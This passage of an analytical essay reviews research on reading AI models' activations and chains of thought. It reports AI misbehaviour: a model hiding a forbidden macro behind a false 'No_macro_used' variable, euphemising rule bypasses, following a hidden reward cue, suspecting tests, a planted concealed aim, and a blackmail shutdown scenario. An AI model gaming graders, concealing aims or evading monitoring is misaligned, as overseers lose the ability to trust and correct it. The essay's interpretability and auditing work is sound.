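This objection shows that many tests of these methods were too easy, but the methods may still read something from the target. Testing this requires facts that are in neither the text nor the verbalizer's knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with imaginary people. Their oracles had trained only on the original model and had no information about these people, and the text contained only a name. The oracles answered about 14% of questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared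 with about 5% for an untrained open model. On a version of the Taboo task, they named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading the model's internals. These scores are low, but recovering the input cannot explain them.

Autoencoders have since passed comparable tests. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of its Taboo versions and recovered the secret word for most of those versions. If both models receive the same text, the subtraction cancels much of what their activations share, so the answer is unlikely to have come from the text.

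Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's age group, native language or historical period. With nearly every wording of the question, Qwen guessed more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the writer's text. The explanations contained information that Qwen represented but couldn't report when asked. However, the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so a more capable model could get this information without the explanations.

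It is harder to learn from an activation what the model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite a later study by Karvonen and others, which tested whether methods like these help predict if changing the prompt will change a model's behaviour. Several of the methods, including natural language autoencoders, did no better than reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would do in other circumstances, in which case a language richer than English would not help.

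## When a model's written reasoning becomes unreadable, is there a meaning to recover?

Some models write chains of thought that no reader can follow, even though a chain of thought should be easier to interpret than an activation because it needs no natural language autoencoder to turn it into words. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) examined how common such text is and whether it is useful to the models.

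### What Jose found

Jose gave 14 models questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and removed the multiple-choice options to make them harder. Ten were reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering: R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek, QwQ and Qwen3 235B from Alibaba, and six Claude models. The other four were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models trained on R1's output.

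Jose split each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o grade how hard each chunk was to read. A score of 1 meant ordinary prose, and scores above 5 meant the chunk was difficult to follow. One chunk that scored 8, from R1's work on a chemistry problem, included the words "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a and one". Soon afterwards, R1 gave 2 as its answer.

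Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote unreadable text but returned to normal English for the final answer. The reasoning usually started clearly and became less readable as it went on, and it was also less readable on harder questions. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote this way. Jose therefore suspected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is adjusted to make the text that led to correct answers slightly more likely. This training typically rewards only the answer, so the model has no incentive to keep its reasoning in readable English.

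Two experiments with QwQ tested whether the unreadable text helped. In the first, Jose cut off the chain of thought at the first chunk that scored 6 or more and made QwQ answer immediately. Jose reported the result both as a 53% fall in accuracy and as a 36% increase in incorrect answers. These figures are compatible if both are relative changes. If QwQ normally got about 40% of the questions right, a 53% fall would leave about 19% right. Wrong answers would then rise from about 60% to 81%, or by a little over a third. (This ignores partially correct answers, so the true figures may differ.)

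In the second experiment, Jose collected 100 attempts at each question and checked whether the attempts with more readable reasoning were more often correct. They were for some questions, but for others they were less often correct. The average correlation was 0.061, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The two results are compatible because they involve different comparisons. The first suggests that QwQ does better with unreadable text than with no text, and the second suggests that it does about as well with unreadable text as with readable text.

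### Doubts about the evidence

R1 is an open model that many companies run on their own servers, and a badly configured server can garble its output. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 part of the study using a different company's server. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no chain of thought scored above 5. R1's error rate also fell, from 40% to 29%. The drop was largest on the questions where the original reasoning had been least readable, from 78% to 48%.

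So the sentence about Mom and the base abstracts probably resulted from a faulty server rather than from how R1 reasons. Jose accepted that bad server set-ups had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. Jose thought the QwQ results were less sensitive to this problem, but wasn't confident.

Legibility grades are also uncertain. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes how difficult it is to reproduce unreadable reasoning in open models and the limitations of using an AI to detect it. Different graders can give the same text different scores, and a grader may penalise Chinese words that make sense in context. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers don't define legibility consistently. A chain of thought can also read smoothly while skipping steps that only a stronger model could fill in.

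Critics also objected to the cutting experiment. Suppose a model adding 12, 30 and 45 writes that 12 and 30 make 42, then some stray words, then that 42 and 45 make 87. Cutting the text at the first stray word also removes the second sum, so the model does worse even if the stray words contributed nothing. Jose repeated the experiment with chunks of only 500 characters and got similar results, but smaller chunks don't solve this problem, because everything after the cut is still removed. The model also has to answer from an abruptly shortened text, which is rare in its training data, and that alone could lower its accuracy.

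A better experiment would delete only the nonsensical words, then retrain the model on the cleaned-up reasoning to get it used to the new style. One critic predicted that accuracy would fall by no more than three percentage points. Jose expected a larger fall for models whose reasoning is, on average, at least as unreadable as that of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, partly because even capable models struggle to tell which words are nonsense. Jose had considered a similar experiment but didn't run it.

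### Three explanations

Jose considered three explanations for unreadable reasoning. First, it may be an artefact of unstable training and do nothing. Second, it may help the model without meaning anything, which Jose calls vestigial reasoning. Reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including words that only happened to precede a good step, and the model may come to rely on those words as triggers. Third, the model may have compressed its reasoning into a private code, or may be using concepts that are hard to put into English.

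| Explanation | Effect of deleting only the unreadable words | Effect of replacing them with other filler | Compared with readable reasoning | Use of odd words across transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training artefact | None, once the model is used to the change | None | No better | No stable role |
| Text that helps without saying anything | Accuracy falls | Little, unless particular words act as triggers | No better | May recur at certain points, but stand for nothing |
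| Compressed or alien concepts | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Better, if the code is more efficient than English | Each word keeps a role that fits what the model is reasoning about |

Jose favoured the second explanation. Accuracy fell after cutting, which seemed to rule out a pure artefact. If the text were a powerful private code, the unreadable attempts should have been more successful than the readable ones, and they were not.

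Neither argument is very strong. The critics' objections leave the artefact explanation open for much of the text. Unreadable text could also help the model despite the near-zero correlation, because a model may write it mainly when it is struggling, and the difficulty of those problems could cancel out the benefit. And the text could have a meaning to recover even if it worked no better than English. If QwQ had its own words for ordinary chemical ideas, its unreadable attempts might succeed just as often as its readable ones.

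So accuracy can show whether a text is useful to the model, but not whether it means anything. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that William Merrill and colleagues at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Each dot gives a model more room to compute before it answers, but the dots don't mean anything. Similarly, the numbers that passed on a love of owls affected another model without being about owls.

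### Is readable reasoning any more meaningful?

The same doubt applies to reasoning in perfect English. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that people should stop treating the text before a model's answer as a record of its thoughts. They call this text "intermediate tokens". It may look like human working because models learn from human writing, but Kambhampati and colleagues think any match with how the model actually reached its answer may be accidental.

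Their most striking evidence comes from models trained on mazes, each paired with the correct path and a trace, a step-by-step record of how a standard search algorithm called A* had found that path. A* follows strict rules, so a program can check whether a trace is valid. The models' traces were only loosely related to their answers, and a model could produce a correct path after an invalid trace.

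They then trained other models with swapped traces, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. These models found correct paths as often as before, or more often. Accuracy dipped only when some traces were correct and others swapped, which suggests that the models benefited from a consistent pattern in the training data rather than from correct traces.

They found something similar with language models that answered questions in English. Models trained on incorrect intermediate steps and correct answers outperformed models trained on correct steps. In another of their studies, R1's long traces were the best for training a smaller model, but readers rated them the least interpretable. Showing people a model's reasoning also made them more likely to accept its wrong answers.

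Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and dismissed the findings of earlier critical experiments by Apple researchers as a training quirk in obsolete models. Researchers on both sides accept that findings about small open models may not apply to the latest commercial ones.

The maze experiments show that a model can benefit from a trace that describes the wrong maze. Such a trace still has content, because it records which squares the search visited, just as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has content even though it is false. The experiments also don't show that a model trained on correct traces makes no use of them. A better test of that would be to change one step in such a model's trace and see whether the answer changes to match, as it did when Gazzaev and colleagues altered an entry in their agents'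 table.

There is also evidence that reading the text as ordinary English is often informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model answered questions about what Astra had done in various tasks, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The second model generally did much better when it could read Astra's chain of thought than when it saw only Astra's actions. Reading the text as English should not help this much if it resembled human reasoning only by accident.

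Kambhampati and colleagues are right that a plausible passage is poor evidence for an answer, but they go too far when they advise researchers to stop looking for meaning in these texts, because some passages may matter even if others don't. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' reasoning had hardly any effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

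### Learning a model's private words

An interpreter can sometimes work out what a strange word means by comparing its uses. OpenAI's o3 wrote chains of thought full of words like "overshadow", "disclaim" and "illusions". According to a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. That frequency alone doesn't show that the word meant anything, and o3 sometimes repeated such words ten or more times in a row. Another comment there attributes most of this repetition to safety training that OpenAI applied later, which would make the repetition an artefact of that training.

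Other words had a more regular use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, the OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) compared versions of o3 from different stages of training. Early versions rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later versions used them more often, and increasingly to refer to someone or something outside the prompt's scenario that was checking or grading the model's work. In one transcript, o3 aimed to look plausible to "watchers", who might run tests.

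The researchers had to review many transcripts by hand to spot these uses. One transcript would not have been enough, since "watchers" could have meant characters in the story. But if the watchers run tests in one transcript, inspect code in another and never appear as characters in either, "whoever is checking the work" is a good guess. An interpreter can then test the guess on new transcripts, or replace the odd word with the English phrase and see whether the model continues the same way.

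Interpreting a model's private use of a word is much easier than Quine's radical translation, because most of the surrounding text is ordinary English. Historians learn what "phlogiston" meant in a similar way, from the sentences around it. A private usage can be vague. The evaluation organisation METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed its tests to the wrong organisation, such as the safety group Redwood Research. Researchers at OpenAI suggest this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

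The meanings researchers have recovered this way are easy to state in English. The reasoning looks more like someone's private shorthand, which has drifted until nobody else can read it, than like alien content. Foreign words in the reasoning are also easy to put into English. In GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5. Evaluators at Apollo Research found that these words often made sense in context, so a dictionary would be enough to read them.

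However, this method is biased towards familiar meanings. A person reviewing transcripts notices that "watchers" has a steady role because they already have the idea of a person who checks work. If "overshadow" had an equally steady role that didn't match any of our categories, its uses might look random. To test for such a role, researchers could train a model to predict from the context where o3 would write the word. If it succeeded, the word would have a pattern of use even though no reader could describe it. The researchers would still have to show that the word stood for something in the reasoning and wasn't just a habit of style.

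Knowing a model's vocabulary doesn't settle why it acted as it did either. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3's reasoning was so long, disjointed and dependent on its own terms that it fit several conflicting explanations of the model's reasons.

### Reasoning without words

A model can also work without words between steps. Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues published in 2024, lets a model pass a vector to its next step instead of choosing a word. Kambhampati and colleagues cite it as evidence that passing vectors can improve accuracy, and they see no reason to restrict a model to words if the text is meant to help the model rather than its readers.

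Interpreters can try to decode these vectors with the part of the model that normally turns its last activation into probabilities for the next word. If a model were working out 3 × 60 + 7, a vector that strongly favoured "180" would suggest the model had done the multiplication. But this procedure always favours some words over others, whatever the vector represents, just as the 2017 method for translating neuralese always returned a phrase from its list. A vector might also represent several possible next steps, and the top word would then describe only one of them.

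Decoding a vector into a sensible English word doesn't prove that the model used the word's meaning, because a vector can influence a model merely by being present. Changing the vector and observing the effect, as Gazzaev and colleagues did with their agents' messages, is more reliable.

A less radical way to reason without words is to do more computation before writing each one. A model with "recurrent depth", also called a looped transformer, runs its input through some of the same layers several times before it produces the next token. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had built part of Astra this way, and that safety experts feared it would hide some of the model's reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* explains that, unlike Coconut's vectors, the results of the extra loops don't accumulate in a separate hidden memory that runs through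 the whole answer, so the model still has to write tokens to carry out long reasoning.

How much this matters depends on the number of loops. Huginn, a research model that Geiping and colleagues described in 2025, could run its loop up to 64 times for each token. Astra probably has far fewer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said its computational depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and the post's guess is three or four loops. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress a written chain of thought. It may let a model use fewer written steps, but so does making an ordinary model larger. One worry is that a developer could later add loops with little effort.

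### How readable the leading models are

Outsiders can rarely check the leading models' reasoning directly, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish raw chains of thought. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, nostalgebraist argues that o3 is the exception, and that reasoning from most other developers' models reads much more like ordinary English. Others reply that developers may have trained those models, deliberately or not, to make their reasoning look readable. If so, its readability would be weak evidence of how models reason without such training, or of whether the text matches what they compute.

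OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that missing text is now a bigger problem than gibberish. Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more often left them empty or nearly empty. These changes accounted for most of the decline in how much a second model could learn from reading the chains, and much of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote more.

Some of Astra's wording was also less clear. In one set of coding tasks, it tended to describe a forbidden workaround as normal code restructuring, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing the rule. A careful reader can translate this euphemism. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside ordinary text about something else.

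Astra can do much more than earlier models without written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. For those tasks there is no private vocabulary to learn, so an interpreter has to work from the model's activations and behavior.

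## What can be known of a model's intentions when its concepts are not ours?

When a model writes little or no reasoning, an interpreter has to infer its aims from its activations and behaviour. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend treatments and orders it not to harm patients. For one drug, the system prints "This treatment is harmless". The sentence has its ordinary English meaning, so it is false if the drug damages patients' livers. The system's activations may represent something else, perhaps that no injury will appear within a year. The system's aim may differ from both. It might be trying to protect patients, keep complaints down or get its recommendations accepted.

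An interpreter can be right about what an output says, and even about what the model represents, but wrong about what the model aims at. The system could represent the liver damage accurately and still print the false sentence, either to deceive the doctors or because training had rewarded short, reassuring answers.

### Filling the gap in "it intends that…"

We normally ascribe an intention by putting one sentence inside another, as in "The system intends that no patient comes to harm". Philosophers call intentions, beliefs and desires propositional attitudes because each relates a person or system to the proposition that the inner sentence expresses. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that to explain an AI system, researchers need to find out what propositional attitudes it has.

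Knowing a model's intentions requires knowing which concepts are active, what proposition they form, and the model's attitude to that proposition. The concepts of killing and of humans could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". A system that represents the proposition that banks often refuse loans to members of some group may believe it, be supposing it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal.

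Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Existing methods can produce only small parts of such a log. For example, researchers trained classifiers on the activations of a model that played Othello to detect which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activations to turn a black piece into a white one, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. These classifiers detect something like beliefs, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals.

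The log could use languages or notation other than English. Its format comes from David Lewis, who imagined an interpreter trying to work out the beliefs and desires of a man named Karl from all the physical facts about him. Each of Lewis's entries states that Karl believes or desires, to some degree and at some time, the proposition expressed by a sentence in our language or Karl's. Chalmers adds that some propositions may not be expressible in either language. The log would then need new notation, which might capture them only imperfectly.

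If a log gives a system's goal only an invented label, such as "K-417", because the goal has no faithful English paraphrase, a reader learns only that the system has some goal. To be useful, the log would also have to record what the system does to achieve K-417, what it gives up for it and what makes it stop. A reader could then learn that the system will switch off its monitoring to achieve K-417, without learning what K-417 is. This describes the goal by its functional role, which would be enough for some decisions.

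The word "intends" may fit a model no better than the English sentence used to state what it intends. "Intends" and "believes" come from the way people explain other people, and Chalmers expects that researchers may need to refine such categories for AI. In a broad sense that doesn't require a mind, even a thermostat has the goal that the room be at 70 degrees. In this sense, a system desires *p* roughly when it acts in ways that would bring about *p* if its beliefs were true. Applying this principle requires a way to tell when *p* has come about. An interpreter who can't tell can still observe which outcomes the system prefers over others, and each preference rules out some possible aims.

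### A concept that passes every test

Suppose that the hospital's system has, instead of our concept of harm, the concept "harm*", which covers only injuries that appear within a year of treatment. Its developers tested it on the records of thousands of patients, and every injury in those records appeared within a year, so "harm" and "harm*" agreed in every test. The hospital then asks about a new drug that relieves pain immediately and causes cancer five years later. The system recommends the drug because it doesn't harm* patients, even though it harms them.

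If an interpreter had reported that the system intends not to harm patients, every test would have supported the report. English can define "harm*", as it can define "grue", but the interpreter wouldn't know the definition. If the concept were alien, there would be no English definition to find.

More tests of the same kind would not help. Suppose the developers left out twenty kinds of case, and a concept either covers each kind or doesn't. Then 2^20 concepts (1,048,576) agree with "harm" on everything they tested, and only one of these also agrees with it on all the rest. Most of the others are arbitrary and unlikely to result from training, but the tests cannot rule out the ones that might well result from it. A classifier trained on activations has the same weakness. If researchers trained it to recognise harm using these patients' records, it would be just as good a classifier for harm*.

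Testing one of the twenty kinds halves the number of candidates, and a single disagreement shows that the concept isn't harm. If the interpreter describes the same injury as appearing after eleven months and then after thirteen, and the system avoids only the earlier one, the interpreter can conclude that the system isn't simply avoiding harm, even without a word for what it is avoiding. A positive conclusion is much harder to justify, because it requires agreement in every case that matters. To find this disagreement, the interpreter has to think of varying the time. If the boundary of an alien concept followed no feature that people notice, the interpreter might find a disagreement only by luck.

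A disagreement can have several causes. The system may lack the information that the drug causes cancer. It may lack any concept that covers both early and late injuries. Or it may have our concept but aim only to avoid injuries that appear early.

| Possible cause | Recommendation once the system learns of the cancer risk | Internal state that responds to early and late injuries alike |
|---|---|---|
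| Ignorance of the risk | Changes | Present |
| No concept of harm like ours | Stays the same | Absent |
| An aim that covers only early injuries | Stays the same | Present |

To fill in the last column, researchers could look at other tasks. If the system uses the same state for early and late injuries when it forecasts which patients will sue, it probably has something like our concept but doesn't apply it when choosing drugs.

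The same difficulty arises when we give an AI system orders. Cappelen and Dever consider a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, under which no AI system may injure a human being or, by inaction, allow one to come to harm. We cannot give this rule to a system that has no concept of injury or harm. They suggest looking instead for one of the system's own concepts that is suitably related to harm. To find one, we could check whether facts about human flourishing help determine what the concept means, and consider what purpose the distinction between flourishing and other lives serves for us.

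Harm* would probably pass that check, since injuries to people determine what counts as harm*, but a rule against harm* permits the cancer drug. A concept can therefore be related to harm and still be unsafe to use in the rule. But the first half of Asimov's law doesn't require a concept with the same meaning as ours. Suppose the system's concept covered every harm and some harmless things, such as a sore arm after a vaccination. A system forbidden to cause any of these would be overcautious, but it would avoid every injury it foresaw. The same concept could cause harm in the second half of the law, because a system that had to prevent sore arms might stop people from getting vaccinated. The developers would need to know whether the system's concept was too narrow or too broad, and they could investigate that with test cases even without a paraphrase.

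### The diamond in the vault

Another approach is to train a system to answer questions about what it represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this could fail even when the answers are easy to state in English.

In a thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. But a video can look good because a thief has tampered with the camera or swapped the diamond for a fake. To predict such a video, the predictor must somehow represent the trick. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure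 of the answers.

Two very different reporters would get all the training questions right:

- A **direct translator** works out the answer from the predictor's state. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and converts it into a human category, such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the planned actions, and gives that as the answer.

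If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". The simulator in effect treats "The diamond is in the room" as meaning that a person would think so. This reading matches the ordinary meaning in every training case, just as harm* matches harm, so the two reporters get identical scores and training doesn't favor either one. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

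Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator and find a counterexample to nearly all of them. A trusted person could operate the building, try to fool other people, then label the cases truthfully, but a reporter could pass by simulating an extremely thorough person. AI assistants could teach people more about the world, but the predictor might still learn things that people could learn only with far more effort. Developers could also favour simpler reporters, since a simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking, but translating the state of a large enough predictor could be even more complicated. They are more hopeful about penalising reporters for using more computation, though this too would fail unless the training questions were hard enough in the right way.

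One of Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples comes close to the case of alien content. Suppose people adopted whatever model of the world made the best predictions. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and people would then no longer know how to use it to label the training cases. They call this an ontology mismatch. They think people might recognise the right correspondence if they saw it, but they have no general account of how.

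Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to plain questions about the world and set aside what an AI is "trying" to do. This restriction is useful when the AI's aim can't be put into English, because questions about what will happen if it carries out its plan, such as whether anyone will get hurt, still have English answers. Christiano and colleagues think that honest answers to such narrow questions may be enough to use AI safely.

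Researchers hoped in 2021 to make significant progress on the problem within a year, but it is still open. Denamganaï wrote in October 2026 that any experiment that labels accounts of a model's state as true or false must either solve the problem or assume it away. Denamganaï tested only claims about the text that the model had read, not claims about its plans or intentions. Reading activations as well as the text can give an interpreter an advantage only on questions that the text leaves open. Questions about a model's aims are often of this kind, so activations could help most where there are no known answers to check an interpretation against.

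*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a way to check explanations of a model's activations against known answers. Its experiments used artificial stories and marketplaces built from fixed templates, so the researchers could calculate exactly what each activation contained and check each claim separately. The experiments did not test whether the explanations described what the model then did with that information.

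Natural language autoencoders remove one reason to expect a human simulator. After the warm start, their training rewards text that helps reconstruct an activation, whether or not people would agree with it. If a fake diamond changes the predictor's activation, mentioning the fake should improve the reconstruction. For a similar reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may report honestly even when the target model would not. How far this helps depends on how much the fake changes the activation.

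### Trying to read Claude's aims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to investigate why Claude models behaved suspiciously. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately.

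Explanations of its activations suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. References to deception appeared only at the point where Claude gave the answer. The researchers concluded that Claude had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. They then used a separate method to trace which features of the activations influenced the answer. Features for "ends in 91" were active while Claude read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that came from the tool.

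That check supports the account of where 491 came from, but it didn't test the claim about deception. The timing is some evidence against a plan, though an explanation could have omitted a plan that contributed little to the reconstruction. It is also unclear what "deception" would mean here. Claude's reply gave the user a true belief about the arithmetic and probably a false one about the tool, and Claude may not have been aiming for either.

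A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to a stated intention. The model's instructions for one task forbade macros, but it used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. The explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task. The model never mentioned this trick in its output, though a reader of the script might have suspected it from the variable's false claim alone.

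The researchers studied this kind of reasoning further in Claude Opus 4.6. They added a line of code to its instructions that rewarded even numbers, then asked for a random odd number. Without the line, Claude always gave an odd number. With it, Claude almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in the explanations, along with a suspicion that the request might be a test.

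The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and altered Claude's activations to match, as they had done with "rabbit" and "mouse" in the rhyming experiment. Claude gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. This is better evidence than the rhyming result that Claude's choice depended on something the explanations described, because the edit changed only the description of the reward. The earlier edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

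Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard that something as a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that it could equally be a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give certain answers, since each would respond to the edit in the same way. The behaviour also changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

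The disagreement matters for predicting what Claude will do elsewhere, though not for determining whether this state influenced its choice of number. If Claude believed that even numbers earned a reward, the belief should also affect other decisions, such as which of two number games it chose to play. A disposition to print even numbers would not affect those decisions.

Another case study concerned whether Claude knew it was being tested. In one scenario, Claude learns that an engineer will shut it down and that he is having an affair. If Claude thinks the situation is a test, its choice not to blackmail him is poor evidence of what it would do in real life. In one transcript, Claude chose not to blackmail him, and its activations showed signs of suspicion that didn't appear in its writing. One explanation contained the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

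To measure how common such suspicions were, the researchers took explanations at 50 random points in each of Claude's responses. They counted Claude as aware in a response if any of the 50 referred to a test. By this measure, Claude was aware in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 it never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and less than 1% for real conversations with users. These percentages are shares of responses, not degrees of belief. In the blackmail scenario, Claude expressed awareness in writing more often than this method detected it.

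Nobody can compare the measure with what Claude believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect the belief. They rewrote prompts to be more realistic and pushed Claude's activations towards or away from the state produced by telling it that it was being tested. The measure generally changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only the artificial style of the prompts would have changed in the same way.

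The second experiment counts somewhat against this objection, because the researchers found the direction by comparing a prompt that mentioned testing with a matched prompt that didn't. But it may only have made Claude represent the topic of testing, rather than believe that it was being tested. The measure does sometimes pick up the topic. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and in both, people were designing evaluations.

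The most direct test of whether an auditor can discover a model's aim used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden aim. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an AI auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases of reward models.

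According to Anthropic, auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Without one, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the purpose that connected them. The choice of layer also mattered, because natural language autoencoders for a later layer produced text about particular habits but not about reward models.

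Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe this result as eliciting the model's latent knowledge, but the conditions were favourable. The verbalizer, which began as a copy of the audited model, had learned from the same invented documents and may have supplied part of the answer. The researchers had also planted the aim using English documents, so an English sentence was certain to fit it. If a model had developed an aim that no English sentence fits, the auditor could at best have reported a similar aim.

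### Yes-or-no answers and fluent mistakes

Experiments can answer many questions about an aim that nobody can state. Researchers could test whether a system will give up K-417 to keep its monitoring switched on, or whether it still avoids injuries when it has no sign that anyone is watching. They can also test what an internal state does. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the label "Texas" had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed this way. The same test would work on a state labelled K-417 if researchers could predict a change they would recognise.

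Such tests are hardest to run on the goals that matter most. As Šekrst and Geld point out, researchers can check explanations of ordinary behaviour in several ways, but when a real model has a hidden goal, they have no record of a planted goal to check an explanation against. A goal might also show only in situations too rare or dangerous to set up.

In those cases, a fluent explanation can be worse than none. If an interpreter reports that the hospital's system intends not to harm patients, the hospital has no reason to follow up its patients for five years. If the interpreter instead provided an entry for K-417 listing the injuries the system avoided in tests, the hospital would plainly see that something was still unknown.

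Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy in people too. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Many didn't notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Their explanations were worded much like explanations of real choices. The experimenters could identify the false ones only because they had recorded the original choice.

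Šekrst and Geld also worry that a regulator might treat an explanation as testimony, or the absence of a worrying explanation as proof of innocence. The second inference would be unsafe, because auditors in the hidden-aim audit failed to find the aim at least 85% of the time, even with the autoencoder.

But fluent explanations can lead researchers to causes they might otherwise miss. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the explanations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The explanations were useful because the researchers could check them against the data.

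The hospital has no such data to check a stated aim against. It would be safer with a plainer report that the system avoided every injury in its tests, that all of those injuries appeared within a year, and that nobody has tested it on injuries that appear later.
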